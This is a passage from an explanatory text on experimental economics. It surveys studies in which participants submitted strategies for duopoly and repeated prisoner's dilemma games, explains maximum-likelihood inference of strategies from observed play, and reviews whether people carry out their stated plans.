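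The 23 remaining programs played 1,012 games, and in 97% of them both firms earned more than in equilibrium. Most programs had a similar structure. For the first one to four rounds, they produced amounts fixed in advance, often reducing output step by step to signal a willingness to cooperate. In the main part of the game, they responded to the other firm. In the last one to four rounds, most switched from cooperating to maximizing immediate profit.

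In the main part, a typical program aimed for an *ideal point*, a pair of outputs that its author considered a fair form of cooperation. The program moved towards this point when the other firm did, and away from it when the other firm moved away. Uhlich and colleagues call this a "measure-for-measure policy". In the prisoner's dilemma, where mutual cooperation is the only reasonable ideal point, it amounts to tit for tat.

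Only five of the 23 programs tried to predict what the other firm would do, and only one ever chose at random. Several students had started with predictions and given them up as useless. Others had used random choices so that nobody could exploit them, then decided that a program had to be predictable for others to cooperate with it. Programs that shared more features with the typical one tended to do better.

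Mitzkewitz (2018), in *Theories of Bounded and Unbounded Rationality in Games of Conflict and Coordination*, concludes from this that game-theoretic rationality is either too strong an assumption or the wrong one for explaining such behaviour. The students wrote strategies in the full formal sense, but they didn't choose them by working out a best reply to a belief about the other player, which is how equilibrium theory explains the choice of a strategy. However, they had discussed their results together for months, so their agreement on one approach may partly reflect the habits of a single seminar.

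In *Experimental Duopoly Markets with Demand Inertia*, Keser compared planned and spontaneous behaviour in another market with two firms. Bonn students played the game directly, while 45 academic economists from 12 countries sent in strategies, which she ran against each other on a computer. Cooperation and competition coexisted in both groups.

### Plans for the repeated prisoner's dilemma

In the 2010s, several economists began to collect plans for prisoner's dilemmas with a random ending, where the chance of another round takes the place of the discount factor. Pedro Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette published one of the main experiments in 2019. Their participants chose an action for the first round and one for each of the four possible results of the previous round. They could therefore form 2⁵ = 32 memory-one plans, including always defect, tit for tat and the memory-one version of grim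 trigger. After some practice, their plans automatically determined their actions. In another version, participants could also choose more complicated plans from a list.

The chance of another round ranged from 50% to 95%. Asking people for their plans had little effect on how often they cooperated. Always defect, tit for tat and grim trigger were all common, and their shares changed with the payoffs and the chance of another round. Win-stay, lose-shift, which recovers quickly from mistakes, was rare.

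A form with five questions can't record a plan that depends on more than the last round. Romero and Rosokha (2017), in *Constructing Strategies in the Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, therefore let people build plans out of "if this, then that" rules of any length. The "if" part lists what both players did in the most recent rounds, and the "then" part gives an action. If several rules fit the history, the longest one applies. Everyone also had to state a first action and a default action for histories that no other rule fits, which makes any set of rules a complete strategy.

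Tit for tat can be written as four rules. The first two are to cooperate in the first round and to cooperate by default. The other two are to defect if the other player defected in the last round, with one rule for each action the player might have taken in that round. Because the rules include the player's own actions, people can also say what they would do after their own mistakes. These plans can therefore show which of the two versions of grim trigger a person is using, which ordinary play cannot show.

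Each session had 60 games with a 95% chance of another round, so the games lasted 20 rounds on average. People first chose their actions directly, then built rules that they could still overrule. Finally they had to lock their rules, which then determined their actions. Payoffs were 50 for defecting against a cooperator, 32 for mutual cooperation, 25 for mutual defection and 12 for cooperating against a defector. Grim trigger is an equilibrium with these payoffs if the chance of another round is at least 18/25, or 72%, so patient players had ample reason to cooperate.

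The interface did not significantly change how often people cooperated. Romero and Rosokha then grouped the plans by the behavior they produced and found that most groups resembled tit for tat, grim trigger or always defect. But many plans also contained a longer rule to defect after several rounds of mutual cooperation. These rules help explain why cooperation fell over the course of a game. They are hard to justify as preparation for the last round, because the expected number of remaining rounds was the same at every point.

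In a later experiment, reported in *Mixed Strategies in the Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Romero and Rosokha (2023) let people include randomization in their plans, and a majority did. With experience, their plans became less random and moved towards the same three pure strategies, so the amount of randomization a study finds may depend on how long its participants have been playing.

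### Inferring a strategy from actions

Most experiments record only actions. To estimate strategies from them, economists usually start with a list of candidates, such as always defect, tit for tat and grim trigger. They assume that each person uses one of these but departs from it by mistake in a fraction *ε* of rounds. If a person's actions agree with candidate *k* in *m* of *n* rounds, the probability of those actions under that candidate is

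(1 − *ε*)ᵐ × *ε*ⁿ⁻ᵐ.

Suppose Ann and Bob play five rounds, and Bob defects only in the second:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob's action | C | D | C | C | C |
| Ann's action | C | C | D | D | D |
| Tit for tat for Ann | C | C | D | C | C |
| Grim trigger for Ann | C | C | D | D | D |
| Always defect for Ann | D | D | D | D | D |

Grim trigger fits all five of Ann's actions, while each of the other two candidates fits only if she made two mistakes. If *ε* is 0.1, her actions have probability 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, under grim trigger and 0.9³ × 0.1², or about 0.007, under either of the others. They are therefore 81 times as likely under grim trigger.

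We don't know how common each strategy is, so we estimate that too. Let *φ*ₖ be the share of people who use candidate *k*. The probability of one person's actions is the average of their probabilities under each candidate, weighted by these shares. We multiply these probabilities for everyone in the experiment and find the shares and error rate that maximize the product. This is called *maximum likelihood* estimation.

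Now suppose Bob defects in every round from the second on. Ann's actions are the same as before, but tit for tat and grim trigger both fit them perfectly. With *ε* at 0.1, the probability of her actions is now about

0.59 × (*φ*(tit for tat) + *φ*(grim trigger)) + 0.007 × *φ*(always defect).

If all the data look like this, we can estimate only the sum of the shares of grim trigger and tit for tat. A population with 60% grim trigger and no tit for tat fits the data exactly as well as one with 30% of each. More games of the same kind would not separate the two strategies. To tell them apart, we need games in which Bob cooperates while Ann is punishing him and at least one more round follows.

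Identifying strategies from play takes at least three rounds, and a game with a random ending may not last that long. With a 50% chance of another round, only a quarter of games reach round three, compared with about 90% if the chance is 95%. A high chance of continuing therefore helps, but it makes sessions long. Uhlich and colleagues preferred a fixed number of rounds, arguing that the chance of another round can't really stay constant because everyone has to go home eventually. Long games take much less time when programs do the playing, as in the locked stage of Romero and Rosokha's experiment.

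Experimenters can also cause deviations on purpose. If a computer reverses each player's intended action with 10% probability, two people who both mean to cooperate will still see at least one defection in 19% of rounds. Their responses show parts of their strategies that would otherwise stay hidden. For example, if the computer turns Ann's first action into a defection and Bob punishes her in the second round, she retaliates in the third if she plays tit for tat, but not if she plays the penalty plan that survives renegotiation.

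Even with such data, the result depends on which candidate strategies the analysis includes. In a 2012 experiment with random mistakes, Drew Fudenberg, David Rand and Anna Dreber estimated that many people used strategies from the tit-for-tat family. Bigoni, Casari and colleagues, in *It's Payback Time*, added to the analysis a strategy they call "Payback", which resembles tit for tat but can be sustained in equilibrium. Payback received most of the support that the original analysis had given to tit for tat. Both analyses used the same actions, but only the second makes the participants' behaviour look consistent with equilibrium.

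Economists can mistake a rarely used rule for an error. Suppose Ann plays tit for tat but adds a rule to defect after ten rounds of mutual cooperation, and Bob plays ordinary tit for tat. They cooperate for ten rounds, she defects in the eleventh, and from then on they take turns defecting. Over 20 rounds, ordinary tit for tat predicts 19 of Ann's actions correctly. An economist whose list of strategies doesn't include her exact plan would probably classify her as a tit-for-tat player who made one mistake, even though that defection ended mutual cooperation. In simulations, Romero and Rosokha found that rules of this kind reduced cooperation but could leave the estimated shares of the standard strategies unchanged.

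People who try to infer strategies from actions face the same ambiguity. In *Observing the Strategies Subjects Identify from Choice Data in a Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, participants saw records of games and built models of the strategies behind them. They identified strategies that ignore the other player, punish defections or count rounds. When several strategies fitted equally well, they tended to choose one that included punishment. If players make the same guess about each other, fear of punishment may deter them from defecting even when the other player's plan doesn't include any.

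### Whether people carry out their plans

A stated plan describes behaviour only if the person would follow it. Several experiments surveyed by Brandts and Charness tested this by collecting plans and then letting people decide again. In one, people planned how long to search for a good price and then made each search decision themselves, and 92% of their decisions matched their plans. In an experiment on trust, people could pay a small fee to change their planned response once they knew what the other player had done. Twelve of 80 did, and six of them became more generous and six less generous. In another, people named the smallest share of a sum of money they would accept and could revise this minimum after seeing the actual offer. They revised it about 6% of the time, mostly when the offer was just below their minimum.

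That last group had made a small threat and then withdrawn it when carrying it out would have cost them money. The same thing happened with a larger threat in an experiment by Theo Offerman and colleagues, in which each player's payoff depended on the next player's choice. Without advice, three of 31 choices contradicted the player's own stated strategy. When the experimenters recommended grim trigger, eight of 30 did. Typically, these players had adopted grim trigger but cooperated when it called for defection. The numbers are small, but they suggest that people may plan harsher lasting punishments than they will carry out, at least if somebody else suggested the plan. In the comparisons of the strategy method with direct response, by contrast, people punished a single selfish act more often than others said they would.

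Low revision rates are not conclusive, though, because people may stick to an earlier answer out of reluctance to change their minds, and would have chosen differently if nobody had asked for a plan. A better test would include a group of people who never state a plan.

Conte and Levati (2011), in *Use of data on planned contributions and stated beliefs*, included such a group. They had 480 students play 15 rounds of a *public goods game*, each time with a new partner. Each player starts a round with 100 units and decides how many to contribute to a common fund. Both players receive 0.8 units for every unit in the fund. Contributing one unit therefore costs the contributor 0.2 units and gives the partner 0.8, so a selfish player contributes nothing.

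In two of the three groups, 300 students stated how much they planned to contribute in the next round. To give them a reason to be honest, Conte and Levati based payments on either the plans or the final contributions, each with probability 1/2. The other 180 students were not asked for plans. Their contributions did not differ significantly from the planners', so asking for plans did not seem to affect behaviour.

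Planned contributions were on average slightly higher than final ones, but the students may not have broken their plans. Each plan was a single number, not a complete strategy, and a student who had meant to match the next partner's contribution might have learned to expect less. Conte and Levati therefore also asked the students what they expected their partners to contribute. They then used a statistical model with an error rate, as in the estimation of repeated-game strategies, to sort the students into three types: those who contribute nothing, those who always contribute the same positive amount, and those who match what they expect from their partner. About half were of the matching type.

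Conte and Levati sorted students into types twice, once using their plans and once using their final contributions. Both methods gave the same type for 79% of students in the group where partners could see the planned and final contributions, and for 77% in the group where partners saw only the final contribution. Six students in the second group planned like selfish players but contributed like matchers, perhaps to make others expect more cooperation. Ten planned to give a fixed amount but behaved selfishly or matched their partners, possibly because they didn't want to be taken advantage of.

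These results support a fairly weak form of consistency. Students classified as the same type in both analyses did not necessarily contribute what they had planned, but the same rule connected their expectations to their plans and to their actions. If we only checked whether planned and actual contributions were equal, we would say that a student had broken a plan even if they had followed that rule exactly after learning something new.
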